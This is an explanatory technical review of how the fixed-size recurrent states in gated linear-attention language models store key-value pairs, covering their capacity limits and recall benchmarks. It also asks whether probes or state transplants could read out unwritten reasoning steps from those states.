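# Do the recurrent states of gated linear-attention language models store reasoning steps that can be read out?

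## What is the recurrent state, and what would a stored reasoning link be?

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token using a memory of the earlier text. The transformer, the design behind most large language models, stores an entry in that memory for every token. Gated linear-attention models instead compress the memory into matrices whose size stays the same however long the text gets. Each matrix, called a recurrent state and written S, works as a small key-value memory. The model writes a content vector under an address vector, and later reads the content back with a similar address.

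Researchers can copy S out of a running model and examine each number in it. In a purely recurrent model, information from distant text can reach the next word only through these matrices, so they are an obvious place to look for facts from the text and for intermediate results the model worked out on its way to an answer. It is hard to tell whether those results are there in a recoverable form, and doing so requires first understanding how the memory works.

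### From a growing cache to a fixed matrix

An attention layer in a transformer computes three vectors from each token: a key k (the address), a value v (the content) and a query q (the address to look up). At token t the layer compares the query with all the keys so far, turns the similarities into positive weights that sum to one, and outputs the weighted average of the values:

o_t = Σ_i exp(k_iᵀ q_t) v_i / Σ_j exp(k_jᵀ q_t)

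Softmax attention is selective because its exponential can give one well-matched key nearly all the weight. But the layer has to keep every key and value. This store, the KV cache, grows with each token, and the layer must read all of it to produce the next token.

Linear attention gets rid of the cache by changing the similarity score. In its simplest form, as Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Gated Linear Attention Transformers with Hardware-Efficient Training*, set it out, the exponential and the normalising denominator both go, and the weight on each value is the plain dot product k_iᵀ q_t. The sum then rearranges:

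Σ_i v_i (k_iᵀ q_t) = (Σ_i v_i k_iᵀ) q_t

The bracket on the right does not depend on the query. A layer can therefore keep it as a running total and discard the individual keys and values:

S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_tᵀ,  o_t = S_t q_t

The first equation describes how the memory S is written, and the second describes how it is read. The term v_t k_tᵀ is an outer product, a matrix whose entry in row a and column b is the a-th number of v_t times the b-th number of k_t. S has d_v rows and d_k columns, where d_v and d_k are the lengths of the value and key vectors. A layer usually has several such memories in parallel, one per head.

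On long sequences, a recurrent state takes up much less memory than an attention cache. *ReplaySSM* (Liou, Nover and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for Nemotron-3-Super, an NVIDIA model of about 120 billion parameters that has both recurrent and attention layers. One recurrent layer's state takes up 4 MiB per sequence, as much as one attention layer's cache for 8,000 tokens (the cache uses a lower numerical precision). At 80,000 tokens, the cache is ten times as large and the state is still 4 MiB.

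*Linear Attention Architectures* (Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues, 2026) points out that the simple version of linear attention loses the sharp selection of softmax and has no way to erase anything. Every key-value pair written stays in the sum. Unless two keys are perpendicular, a read at one also picks up part of the other's value. This error is called interference. Only d_k directions can be mutually perpendicular, so S can hold at most d_k pairs without it.

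### Forgetting and overwriting

Two changes to the write make the memory more usable. One is a forget gate, a number α_t between 0 and 1 that the layer computes from the current token and uses to shrink the old state before writing:

S_t = α_t S_{t-1} + v_t k_tᵀ

Unrolling the recurrence shows that a read at token t now returns each v_i with weight k_iᵀ q_t, as before, times the product of all the gates since token i. A constant gate of 0.99 would leave about 37 percent of a write after 100 tokens. A gate near zero erases almost everything in memory, which is useful when the text changes subject. But because the gate is a single number, it fades every association at the same rate, so a layer can't drop one without weakening all the others.

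The delta rule is the more surgical change. The layer begins with a read at the new key, which gives S_{t-1} k_t, the content that the memory already returns for that address. It subtracts this from the new value, and writes only the difference, scaled by a write strength β_t between 0 and 1:

S_t = S_{t-1} + β_t (v_t − S_{t-1} k_t) k_tᵀ = S_{t-1}(I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length*, describe the update as replacing the old value at a key with a new one. For keys of unit length, β_t = 1 replaces the old value completely, β_t = 0 leaves it unchanged, and intermediate values of β_t store a blend of the old and new values. They also interpret the formula as one step of gradient descent on the squared error ½‖S k_t − v_t‖², with β_t as the learning rate.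 In this interpretation, S is a small linear model that keeps training to map keys to values as the text is processed.

Yang and colleagues show that under the delta rule, the state S is still a plain sum of outer products, Σ_i u_i k_iᵀ, but u_i is the scaled correction rather than the value itself. This matters for inspecting S because what each token adds depends on the tokens before it, and a token whose value the memory already predicted adds almost nothing.

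Gated DeltaNet, the most widely used layer of this type, has both mechanisms. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, define it as

S_t = α_t S_{t-1}(I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ

with the usual read o_t = S_t q_t. Setting α_t to 1 recovers the pure delta rule, and setting it near 0 clears the memory. The layer also scales keys and queries to length one, and passes queries, keys and values through a short convolution, a filter that mixes in the last few tokens.

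"Gated Delta Networks" also tests what each mechanism contributes. Models of 1.3 billion parameters, trained under identical conditions, had to return a value paired with a key somewhere in a long filler text. Repetitive synthetic filler leaves little to store, so that version mainly measures retention. At 8,000 tokens, DeltaNet, which has the delta rule but no gate, scored 98.8 percent, and Gated DeltaNet scored 91.8. Mamba-2, which has a gate but no delta rule, fell from 98.8 percent at 2,000 tokens to 30.4 at 8,000. With real essays as filler, DeltaNet scored 18.6 percent at 4,000 tokens, Mamba-2 56.2 and Gated DeltaNet 92.2. The essays fill the memory with material that only a gate can clear out. Gaps of a few points would mean little in models this small, but these gaps are larger. Gated DeltaNet also dropped to 29.6 percent when the essays reached 8,000 tokens.

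### Two pairs, worked through

A memory with two-dimensional keys and values is small enough to compute by hand. The state starts at S = 0 and receives two writes, first v1 = (3, 1) at k1 = (1, 0), then v2 = (1, 2) at k2 = (0.6, 0.8). Both keys have length one and their dot product is 0.6, so they overlap substantially.

The additive rule sums the two outer products, which gives S the rows (3.6, 0.8) and (2.2, 1.6). Because the keys overlap by 0.6, each read returns the correct value plus 0.6 times the other value. A read at k1 returns (3.6, 2.2) instead of v1, and a read at k2 returns (2.8, 2.6) instead of v2.

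Under the delta rule with α = β = 1, the first write is the same because the memory is empty. Before the second write, the layer reads at k2 and gets (1.8, 0.6), which comes from the first pair because the keys overlap. It subtracts this from v2 and writes the remainder, (−0.8, 1.4). S now has the rows (2.52, −0.64) and (1.84, 1.12). A read at k2 returns (1, 2), which is exactly v2. A read at k1 returns (2.52, 1.84), so the first value is still wrong, though by less than it would be without the subtraction. With these settings, the delta rule guarantees that the latest value can be read back exactly, but writing it can introduce errors in older values whose keys overlap with the new one.

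The table adds the same two writes with a forget gate of 0.5 at the second token.

| Update | Read at k1 (true value 3, 1) | Read at k2 (true value 1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | (3.6, 2.2) | (2.8, 2.6) |
| Additive with gate, α = 0.5 | (2.1, 1.7) | (1.9, 2.3) |
| Delta rule, β = 1 | (2.52, 1.84) | (1, 2) |
| Gated delta rule, α = 0.5, β = 1 | (1.56, 1.52) | (1, 2) |

The two memories differ most when a key is reused. If the second write had also gone to k1, the additive memory would return the sum of the two values, (4, 3), while the delta-rule memory would return only the second value, (1, 2). The delta-rule behaviour is better for text in which something changes, such as a variable that gets a new number halfway through a calculation. It also means that an intermediate result can disappear from S because the model overwrote it.

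### The rest of the family, and who uses it

Several other layers vary the same two mechanisms. Mamba-2 uses the gated additive rule with one gate per head. GLA (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) also writes additively but has a separate gate for each key channel (each column of S), so parts of the memory can fade at different speeds. Kimi Delta Attention, from Moonshot AI, adds these per-channel gates to the delta rule. RWKV-7, introduced in *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), also varies the write strength by channel and can erase at one key while writing at another.

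| Layer | Update of S_t |
|---|---|
| Linear attention | S_{t-1} + v_t k_tᵀ |
| Mamba-2 | α_t S_{t-1} + v_t k_tᵀ |
| GLA | S_{t-1} Diag(α_t) + v_t k_tᵀ |
| DeltaNet | S_{t-1}(I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ |
| Gated DeltaNet | α_t S_{t-1}(I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ |
| Kimi Delta Attention | S_{t-1} Diag(α_t)(I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ |
| RWKV-7 | S_{t-1}(Diag(α_t) − κ_t (β_t ⊙ κ_t)ᵀ) + v_t k_tᵀ |

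Diag(α_t) is a matrix with the per-channel gates on its diagonal, κ_t is RWKV-7's separate removal key, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors channel by channel.

These layers have moved from research prototypes into large open models, nearly always as hybrids with some softmax attention. Liou and colleagues list Nemotron-3, Qwen3.5 through Qwen3.8, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3-Flash as production hybrids. The Nemotron-3 models they tested use Mamba-2 layers, and the Qwen3.5 models use Gated DeltaNet. IBM's Granite 4.0-H models also combine Mamba-2 with attention. According to Kimi's announcement, K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka counts 69 Kimi Delta Attention layers among the 93 layers of its text backbone. The newer K3.1 Pro keeps all 69.

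The usual design repeats a block of three recurrent layers followed by one attention layer. Raschka finds this pattern in Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5 and the earlier Kimi Linear, and explains it as a compromise. A fixed-size state is efficient but also a bottleneck, and the occasional attention layer can still reach earlier tokens directly. Qwen describes the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 as having 64 layers, of which 48 are Gated DeltaNet and 16 are attention. Each recurrent layer has 48 value heads of dimension 128, which gives 786,432 numbers of state per layer and about 38 million in the whole model.

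Purely recurrent models still exist, but they are much smaller than the hybrids. The released RWKV-7 models have 0.19 to 2.9 billion parameters and a 64 × 64 state per head. *SPARE* (Wan, Zheng and Chen, 2026) uses a pure Gated DeltaNet with 1.3 billion parameters. Its 24 layers have eight heads each, with a 256 × 256 state per head, or about 12.6 million numbers in all. In a pure model, distant information must have come through S, since the short convolution reaches back only a few tokens, but in a hybrid it may be in the attention layers' cache. A result from one type of model therefore needs checking before anyone applies it to the other.

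### What a reasoning link is

A reasoning link is an intermediate result that joins two steps of an inference. Someone who answers "What is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands?" may go from the tower to France and then from France to Paris. France is the link, and it appears in neither the question nor the answer.

"France" could end up in a recurrent state in three quite different ways.

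The text may state the link directly. If the prompt contains the sentence "The Eiffel Tower stands in France", a layer can write something that represents France under a key that represents the tower. Recovering France from S afterwards shows that the layer stored a stated pair, which is what these layers are designed to do and requires no inference.

The model may instead write the link out. Many current models produce a chain of thought, a passage of intermediate steps in ordinary language, before they answer. Each token of that passage goes back into the model as input, so the recurrent layers process "the tower is in France" just as they would if the user had typed it. The model has reasoned and the link has entered S, but S holds it as input text, and a person could read the same link in the transcript.

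The remaining possibility is that the model derives the link without writing it. For example, it answers "Paris" at once without mentioning France, while a matrix inside it represents France. This is the only case that would be hidden reasoning, and the only one in which reading S would reveal a step missing from the transcript.

Nothing in the update rules prevents this, though they restrict how it can happen. In Gated DeltaNet every write adds a matrix of rank one, and Wan and colleagues note that the rows of S therefore always lie in the span of past keys. The columns are likewise combinations of past values. So the simplest way for an unwritten result to get into S is inside some token's value vector. A layer computes that vector from the token's representation at its own depth in the network. In the lowest layer this reflects little beyond the token and its neighbours. Further up, it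 can include whatever the layers below have read from their own states and processed. If those layers have already turned "the country where the Eiffel Tower stands" into a representation of France, the next layer can write France to its memory, and a later token can read it. (There is a less direct route. The factor I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ transforms what the state already contains, so in principle a sequence of updates can do some computing by itself.)

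S matters to the reasoning only when the model derives a link at one token and needs it at a later one. A model that reads the whole question and then answers might derive both France and Paris while processing a single token, as that token's representation passes up through the layers. The recurrent layers may still write a copy of France to S, but no later computation depends on it. Any experiment that looks for hidden links has to make the model carry a link from one token to another, or at least check that it does.

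The Eiffel Tower is a clear example but a poor test, because it is in Paris and a model could link the tower directly to the city without first identifying the country as France. The Taj Mahal is a better test because it is in Agra, while India's capital is New Delhi.

In *A Survey on Latent Reasoning*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2025) use "latent reasoning" to mean multi-step inference that takes place in a model's continuous internal representations rather than in words. They count the matrix states of linear attention among the structures that could carry it. One advantage they name is bandwidth, since a token conveys about 15 bits, whereas a vector of 2,560 16-bit numbers has room for 40,960. A drawback they name is that people can no longer read the intermediate steps.

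The bandwidth figure measures the storage available, not how much of it a model fills with reasoning. By the same count, the 1.3-billion-parameter Gated DeltaNet that Wan and colleagues used has a state of about 400 million bits, but it scores 70.5 percent on their four-choice retrieval test, where guessing would score 25 percent. The survey's classification is also not evidence about any given model, because a recurrent state that could carry unwritten links may not hold any.

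### Stored, decodable, used

Claims about what is "in" a state tend to run together three things that need separate evidence.

A state S *stores* a link if S differs according to what the link is, so that some procedure, however complicated, could tell the cases apart. This is a weak claim, because almost any change to the text alters the matrices somewhat. A link is *decodable* if a reader specified by the researcher recovers it from S on texts not used to build the reader. The model *uses* the link if its later output depends on it, so that changing only the link inside S changes the answer to match.

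The two-pair memory shows that a state can store a value that an analyst can decode even if the model never uses it. After the additive writes, a read at k1 returned (3.6, 2.2) instead of the true value (3, 1), but v1 was still recoverable from the state. The query (1, −0.75) is perpendicular to k2 and has a dot product of exactly 1 with k1, so a read with that query returns (3, 1). An analyst who knows both keys can work out this query and recover v1 exactly. Whether the model uses that exact value depends on whether the layer ever produces a query in that direction. If the layer always looks up k1, the model only ever gets (3.6, 2.2).

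The model can also use information that a reader cannot decode. Suppose the keys change from one text to the next. The model computes a suitable query each time and retrieves the value. A reader that applies one fixed formula to the entries of S would fail, because the formula that worked for the last text's keys is wrong for this one's. A failed decoding would therefore be weak evidence that the state was empty.

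Each of the last two claims has a standard tool. A linear probe, which tests decodability, is a linear classifier or regression that a researcher fits to predict some property from the numbers in S, such as which country the link is. Even as a test of decodability, a high score can mislead, for instance when the probe predicts the country from a stored trace of the tower's name. A transplant copies a state, or part of one, from one run of the model into another to see whether the output changes to match the copied state.

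Transplanting a state from one run into another can test whether the model uses information stored in it, but what the test shows depends on what the experimenter copies. Suppose the experimenter copies the entire state from a run on the Taj Mahal question into a run on the Eiffel Tower question, and the model then answers "New Delhi". This is only weak evidence that the model used a stored link to India, because the copied state also contains the Taj Mahal, and the model could have worked out the country afresh after the transplant. To show that the model uses a stored link, the experimenter has to change the country and leave the monument in place, which requires first knowing where in S the country is stored.

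## How many key-value pairs can a fixed-size state hold?

A state S with 128 key channels can return at most 128 freely chosen values exactly. It can hold several hundred pairs if the reader only has to recognise the right value among known candidates. A trained model can fail with as few as four pairs if it never learned which tokens to store. These limits have different causes, and all of them affect any search of S for a reasoning link.

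### Interference

Suppose an additive memory without a gate has received n pairs, and every key has length one. A read at key k_i returns

S k_i = v_i + Σ_{j≠i} (k_jᵀ k_i) v_j

The first term is the value that belongs to the key, and the sum is the interference that leaks in from the other pairs.

Assuming random keys gives a useful estimate of the sum's size. The squared overlap between two random unit keys averages 1/d_k, because the squared components of a unit vector add up to one and a random vector is equally likely to point in any direction. Leaks from different pairs are as likely to cancel as to reinforce each other, so on average their powers (squared lengths) add. If all values have the same length, the expected power of the interference is therefore (n − 1)/d_k times that of the signal. For 33 pairs and 128 key channels, this ratio is 32/128, or 0.25, so the interference is about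 half as long as the signal. At 129 pairs, the two are about equally long.

A better write rule can improve on this, up to a limit. If the keys are linearly independent, meaning that no key is a weighted sum of the others, then some matrix S returns every value exactly, even where the keys overlap. But a space of d_k dimensions can contain at most d_k linearly independent keys. Any further key is a weighted sum of those keys, and because a read is a matrix multiplication, it must return the same weighted sum of their values. In the two-pair memory worked through earlier, the key (0, 1) equals 1.25 k2 − 0.75 k1. Any S that returns (3, 1) at k1 and (1, 2) at k2 must therefore return (−1, 1.75) at (0, 1), even if the layer was trying to store a different value there. Neither a gate nor the delta rule can remove this limit, because the limit comes from how the layer reads.

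Beyond the limit, the memory gets worse gradually. An overfull S still contains a trace of everything, but every read is noisier. *Triadic Linear Attention* (Sieberling, Runwal and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with memories that discard whole entries when full, such as attention restricted to a window of recent tokens.

Trained keys are not random, so they can interfere with each other less or more than random keys would. A model can learn to give unrelated items nearly perpendicular keys, which reduces interference. It may also give similar keys to items it represents similarly, which increases it. *A Geometry-Based Capacity Theory for Finite-Feature Associative Memory* (2026) splits the retrieval error of one kind of outer-product memory into a part that shrinks as the memory gets larger and a part that comes from the geometry of the representations. If the same split holds for language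 models, a larger state would not fully remove the interference between France and Belgium when the model represents them similarly.

### Why a noisy read can still give the right answer

A language model rarely needs to recover v_i exactly, because it has to choose a token from a finite vocabulary and a noisy vector can still lie closer to the right candidate than to any other.

If the values are random vectors of length one with 128 channels, and each candidate is scored by its dot product with the read, the right candidate scores about 1. The noise from 33 pairs has a length of about 0.5, but it is spread over 128 directions, so its component along any one of them is only about 0.04. Wrong candidates therefore score within roughly 0.1 of zero, and the right one is easy to identify. With 500 pairs, the noise along any one direction is still only about 0.17, so the right value would usually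 score higher than a thousand alternatives. This holds even though the total noise is nearly twice as long as the signal, which would make an analyst looking at the raw vector think the value was lost.

The number of recognisable pairs therefore grows with the total number of entries, d_k times d_v, whereas the number of exact ones grows only with d_k. One measured rule is about one pair per 32 entries. The argument applies to a real model only to the extent that the model's values are as well separated as random vectors, and they may not be.

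A probe that only has to choose among 20 countries can likewise succeed even if nobody could recover the value vector from the state with any accuracy. Decoding is therefore easier than the interference formula suggests, and a good classification score is weak evidence of how precisely the state stores anything.

### How long a pair lasts

The memory described so far has no gate. A constant gate of 0.99 leaves 0.7 percent of a write after 500 tokens, while a gate of 0.999 leaves 61 percent. Their half-lives are 69 and 693 tokens. The difference would be hard to notice in a single update, but it determines whether a pair survives over a few pages of text.

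A slower gate keeps the memory fuller, which increases interference. If every token writes a pair, the accumulated interference levels off at that of about 50 fresh pairs with a gate of 0.99 and about 500 with a gate of 0.999, however long the text. Suppose there are 128 key channels and the value was written 500 tokens ago. At 0.99, it is far too weak to pick out from the interference. At 0.999, it still has 61 percent of its strength against noise of about 0.17 per direction, so a reader with a short list of candidates could still find it.

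A single gate per head shrinks the old signal and the old interference by the same factor, so scaling the state back up would recover both, apart from rounding errors. An old value becomes hard to read because newer writes are added at full strength. How long a key-value pair lasts therefore depends on both the gate and what the model writes afterwards. The model controls both, and it can preserve a pair through filler text by holding the gate near 1 and writing little.

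The delta rule forgets too, even without a gate. At full write strength (β = 1) and with random later keys, each write removes an average of 1/d_k of an older pair's remaining strength, which leaves about 37 percent after 128 writes into 128 channels. A model can protect old pairs by using a small β for unimportant tokens, but it has to learn to do so.

### The standard test and where it came from

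Researchers usually measure recall with a synthetic test called multi-query associative recall (MQAR). Each sequence lists key-value pairs, such as B with 7, K with 2 and R with 9. It then repeats several of the keys, and the model must give the value for each. The pairs change between sequences, so the model can't memorize them in its weights and has to read them from the text.

The work behind the test predates today's gated delta-rule models but shaped the research that followed. In *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) pointed out that linear attention can exceed its capacity once a sequence has more tokens than the keys have dimensions. They also found that additive memories are bad at editing what they have stored, and proposed the delta rule for linear transformers.

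Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) introduced MQAR in *Zoology*. They trained 17 language models, some with attention and some with gated convolutions, which combine gates with filters over the text. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was up to 2.1 points higher for the convolutional models. Recall of information from earlier in the text accounted for 82 percent of the gap. An attention model with 70 million parameters beat a convolutional one with 1.4 billion on associative recall. The convolutional models did not have the matrix states discussed here, so these results give a reason to use MQAR but do not measure S.

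The next paper from the same group, *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (2024), introduced a linear-attention model called Based. Sieberling and colleagues credit the paper with identifying the trade-off between recurrent state size and recall. In *Repeat After Me* (2024), Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can copy strings of exponential length, while any model with a fixed-size state fails once the strings are long enough. They also found that pretrained transformers were far better at copying and retrieving text than state space models, the family that includes Mamba.

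A state of b bits can distinguish at most 2^b texts, so copying must fail once a text takes more than b bits to specify. But this bound is very loose. The pure Gated DeltaNet described earlier has a state of about 400 million bits, enough for more than 25 million tokens at 15 bits per token. Models of this kind lose information after a few thousand tokens, so something other than raw storage must be limiting them.

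Bouhadjar, Fabre and colleagues (2026) note in *Dissecting Linear Recurrent Models* that papers on newer architectures have dropped MQAR because its regular sequences of pairs are too simple. They built tasks in which irrelevant items interrupt the sequence, and found that gates and rapid forgetting helped recall in small models. Forgetting is of little use in plain MQAR, because almost everything in the list may come up again and a model can do well by storing all of it in its state.

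### Toy models: how recall grows with the state

Several experiments from 2026 vary the state while holding most other things fixed. They use tiny networks trained only on synthetic tasks, so causes are easier to identify, but the absolute numbers are a poor guide to what to expect from a language model.

Sieberling and colleagues ran the cleanest test of the link between state size and recall. They used a two-layer model with plain linear attention and a 16 × 16 state in each of four heads per layer, and removed everything else that might help, including convolutions, gates and the delta rule. They enlarged the state by giving each value a second key. If the second key has E entries, the product of the two keys acts as one key with 16E entries, and the state is E times as large. On lists of 32 to 4,096 pairs, each doubling of E roughly doubled the number of pairs the model could handle,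 as the interference argument predicts. At E = 16, the model stored about 16 times as many pairs as the original with only 1.08 times the parameters, not counting the token embeddings.

The thresholds are less regular when the model has a gate and a convolution. In *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers*, Zhang (2026) trained four-layer gated linear-attention models of width 128 and varied the state dimension m from 4 to 128. The total state size was proportional to m. For each number of pairs, Zhang recorded the smallest m that reached 90 percent accuracy, using five training runs with different random starting weights and data order.

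| Pairs | Median m needed | Range over five seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 4 to 16 |
| 16 | 32 | 16 to 64 |
| 24 | 64 | 32 to 128 |

Softmax attention was nearly perfect throughout. Linear attention without a gate could recall 8 pairs, but its accuracy was only about 10 percent with 16 or 24 pairs, even at its best state size.

Tripling the number of pairs raised the median m required eightfold, so the requirement seems to grow faster than the number of pairs. These results don't reliably support a scaling law, because m took only powers of two and the required m differed by a factor of four between seeds. Some training runs also failed to make use of a state that was evidently large enough. With 16 pairs and m = 16, two seeds reached 92 percent and another only 35.

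### Toy models: room to store, and learning to store

*Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (Boesch and Wee, 2026), the largest of these controlled studies, examines the difference between a state's capacity and how much of it a model uses. Boesch and Wee fixed the state at 1,024 entries and compared one-layer models with about 29,000 parameters, switching the gate, the delta-rule erasure, and the short convolution on or off one at a time. The paper is a preprint that they call preliminary.

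The hardest setting had 32 pairs and 32 key channels, which allow at most 32 independent keys. Values came from 26 tokens. A model that ignored the pairing and named a random value from the list would score about 7 percent. The table gives the share of correct answers, averaged over 10 seeds (20 for Gated DeltaNet without the convolution).

| Layer | Without convolution | With convolution |
|---|---|---|
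| Gated DeltaNet | 51.8% | 98.3% |
| RWKV-7 | 65.3% | 99.2% |
| RWKV-7, erasure switched off | 39.0% | 95.8% |
| Mamba-2 (the authors' own version) | 15.1% | 59.2% |

The convolution made the largest difference, even though it adds nothing to the recurrent state. This is probably because the key and its value arrive as two consecutive tokens, but a layer computes the k and v of each write from a single position. Something has to combine the two tokens before the layer can store them as a pair, and the convolution, a filter over the last four tokens, does this directly.

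To check that the models were reading the pairs, Boesch and Wee reshuffled which value went with which key in the test sequences and scored the models against the old answers. Accuracy fell to about chance, as expected. They also tried other learning rates. At a higher rate, Gated DeltaNet without the convolution rose from 51.8 to 87.0 percent, which reduced the convolution's advantage to about 13 points. Mamba-2 without the convolution stayed below 18 percent at every rate they tried. The official version of Mamba-2 did much better than their own, reaching 86.7 percent at the same state size and 95.5 percent after tuning. The table is therefore weak evidence that Mamba-2 stores key-value pairs poorly, though it is good evidence of what the convolution does in this setting.

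Adding a convolution to the model reduced the benefit of the erasure step from 26 points to 3.4. The gate made no measurable difference to average recall. The paper's discussion section still lists a loss of recall from the gate, but that loss disappears in the paper's 20-seed comparison. The lack of effect here doesn't conflict with the benefit that Bouhadjar and colleagues found, since their tasks include irrelevant material to forget and this one has none. When Boesch and Wee gave the models a state sixteen times larger, every variant solved every setting.

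In the second experiment, a sequence begins with only four pairs, continues with distractor tokens, and ends with one query. Two-layer versions of the recurrent models, including Gated DeltaNet with its convolution, scored at chance (about 2 percent) in all 45 runs, whether the sequence had 64, 128 or 256 tokens. Attention scored 100 percent every time.

A shortage of space can't explain the chance-level accuracy, because similar models had stored 32 pairs. Gradual fading doesn't fit either, because accuracy was no better at 64 tokens than at 256. Boesch and Wee attribute the failure to the training signal. They argue that the model has to learn to write the four pairs and ignore the distractors, but it gets feedback on only one token at the end, and meanwhile the distractors overwrite the pairs. The scores support the claim about weak feedback better than the claim about overwriting, because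 a model that never learned to write the pairs would also score at chance, and it would have no stored pairs to overwrite.

The repair was a curriculum that varied the gap between the pairs and the query at random during training, from zero up to the full length, so the model also saw easy cases. With no change to the architecture, accuracy at the full gap rose from 2.1 to 100 percent in the best runs, and seven of ten seeds got above 80 percent. With feedback on several queries per sequence but no curriculum, one of ten did. Most of these runs used a bidirectional model, which processes the sequence in both directions. A version that reads only forwards, as an ordinary language model does, succeeded with five of ten seeds when trained with both the curriculum and the extra feedback.

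Longer sequences needed more careful schedules. At 256 tokens, the random-gap curriculum failed in all nine runs, while a curriculum that lengthened the gap step by step succeeded in four of five. At 512 tokens, the step-by-step curriculum failed in all six runs, but one that lengthened the gap only while the model's accuracy held up succeeded in all six.

Boesch and Wee report that the curriculum also worked on models of 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, which they had converted from transformers into bidirectional recurrent models. However, every converted model that solved the task with the tokens it had trained on scored at chance with tokens held out from training. These models had learned to store the particular tokens they trained on and had not learned a general-purpose memory.

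If a reasoning step cannot be found in the state, the cause may be training rather than limited capacity. A model can have ample room for an intermediate result and still never store it if training did not reward carrying that result across many tokens.

### Language models with several keys to tell apart

Results from models trained on ordinary text are less controlled but closer to the systems people use. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026) compared layers with equal state sizes in 1.3-billion-parameter models, each trained on 100 billion tokens.

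Their new layer changes one thing about the delta rule. In Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention, a single number β_t sets both how much old content the layer erases and how much new content it writes. Gated DeltaNet-2 uses two separate gates, with one value per channel:

S_t = S_{t-1} Diag(α_t)(I − (b_t ⊙ k_t) k_tᵀ) + (w_t ⊙ v_t) k_tᵀ

The erase gate b_t selects which key channels the layer uses to look up old content to remove. The write gate w_t selects which channels of the new value the layer writes to the state. If every entry of both gates equals β_t, the formula becomes that of Kimi Delta Attention.

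The most relevant test is from RULER, a collection of synthetic long-text tasks. The model has to retrieve one of several key-value pairs hidden in a text, so it must distinguish between similar pairs. The table shows accuracy in percent for the purely recurrent models.

| Layer | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | 29.0 | 21.2 | 21.4 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 58.0 | 37.0 | 27.8 |
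| Kimi Delta Attention | 54.0 | 44.2 | 28.0 |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | 72.6 | 51.4 | 37.8 |

Separating the two gates helped at every length, but the best layer still missed more than a quarter of the answers at 1,000 tokens. With a single pair hidden in repetitive filler, the same model scored 97.8 percent at 8,000 tokens. These models evidently hold one pair for a long time much more easily than they tell several apart.

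Hatamizadeh and colleagues also trained a version that kept both gates but wrote additively, without first subtracting what the memory already returned. It predicted text almost as well as the full model, but scored 6.9 points lower on the several-keys test at 4,000 tokens and 17.7 points lower on a single-pair test with long, random values at 2,000 tokens. So the correction step matters in real models, even though its advantage nearly vanished in the toy models once they had a convolution. This difference may arise because ordinary text fills the state with far more than a list of pairs.

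Small differences in these tables are weak evidence that one design is better than another. Gated DeltaNet-2 scored 31.8 percent on that random-value test at 4,000 tokens and the older Gated DeltaNet scored 60.6 percent, the reverse of the general pattern. Scores can also differ greatly between separately trained models of the same design. On the test with one pair in repetitive filler at 8,000 tokens, the Mamba-2 model in this comparison scored 55.8 percent and the one in the original Gated DeltaNet paper scored 30.4 percent, although both have 1.3 billion parameters.

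A larger state also helps language models, though less than the toy results would suggest. Sieberling and colleagues added their second key to Gated DeltaNet and averaged its scores on six tasks that require finding information in real documents. At 1.3 billion parameters, a state eight times as large raised the average from 36.1 to 44.4 percent. At 400 million, it raised the average from 26.2 to 33.1 percent, closing less than half of the gap to a transformer of about the same size, which scored 41.6 percent.

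## Why do trained language models recall less than their state could hold?

*Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (Lindqvist and Orvieto, 2026) reports that one DeltaNet layer, trained only to recall, can give the right value for 3,442 of 4,096 key-value pairs. It also reports that when a DeltaNet language model with twenty layers of that size, trained on ordinary text, reads a 4,096-token passage and then the same passage again, it predicts each token of the second copy little better than if it had never seen the first. Together, these results make it unlikely that a shortage of space explains the language model's poor recall.

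### The gap in ordinary text

Lindqvist and Orvieto trained five language models of about 340 million parameters on 15 billion tokens of web text. One used softmax attention. The other four used GLA, DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet or Kimi Delta Attention in otherwise similar layers. Each recurrent layer had eight heads, each with a 128 × 128 state, for a total of 131,072 entries per layer.

To find places where memory matters, they searched 16 million tokens of unseen text for rare pairs of adjacent tokens that had already appeared in the same context. A model is unlikely to know such a pair from training, so it has to look back to predict the second token. These tokens made up 1.7 percent of the text. The table shows how much higher each recurrent model's loss was than the softmax model's. Loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability a model gives to the correct token, measured in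 nats.

| Token to predict | DeltaNet | GLA | Gated DeltaNet | Kimi Delta Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tokens | +0.04 | +0.02 | +0.01 | −0.02 |
| Repeated rare pair, 1–511 tokens back | +0.12 | +0.15 | +0.09 | +0.07 |
| Repeated rare pair, 512 or more tokens back | +0.46 | +0.56 | +0.39 | +0.33 |

These gaps mean that, for distant pairs, the softmax model typically gave the right token 1.4 to 1.75 times as much probability. The models were nearly equal on ordinary tokens, with Kimi Delta Attention slightly ahead of softmax. Recall affects so few tokens that the deficit barely changes a model's average loss.

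The gap also depends on the cue, meaning the token just before the one to be recalled. Lindqvist and Orvieto looked at rare tokens on their second appearance, at least 512 tokens after the first. When the preceding token differed from the first time, the recurrent models trailed softmax by only 0.02 to 0.20 nats. When it was the same, they trailed by 0.52 to 0.85 nats. All the models did better with the matching cue, but softmax improved much more. So relative to softmax, the recurrent models were weakest at what a key-value memory is for, looking up an item by an exact cue.

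### How much one layer can hold

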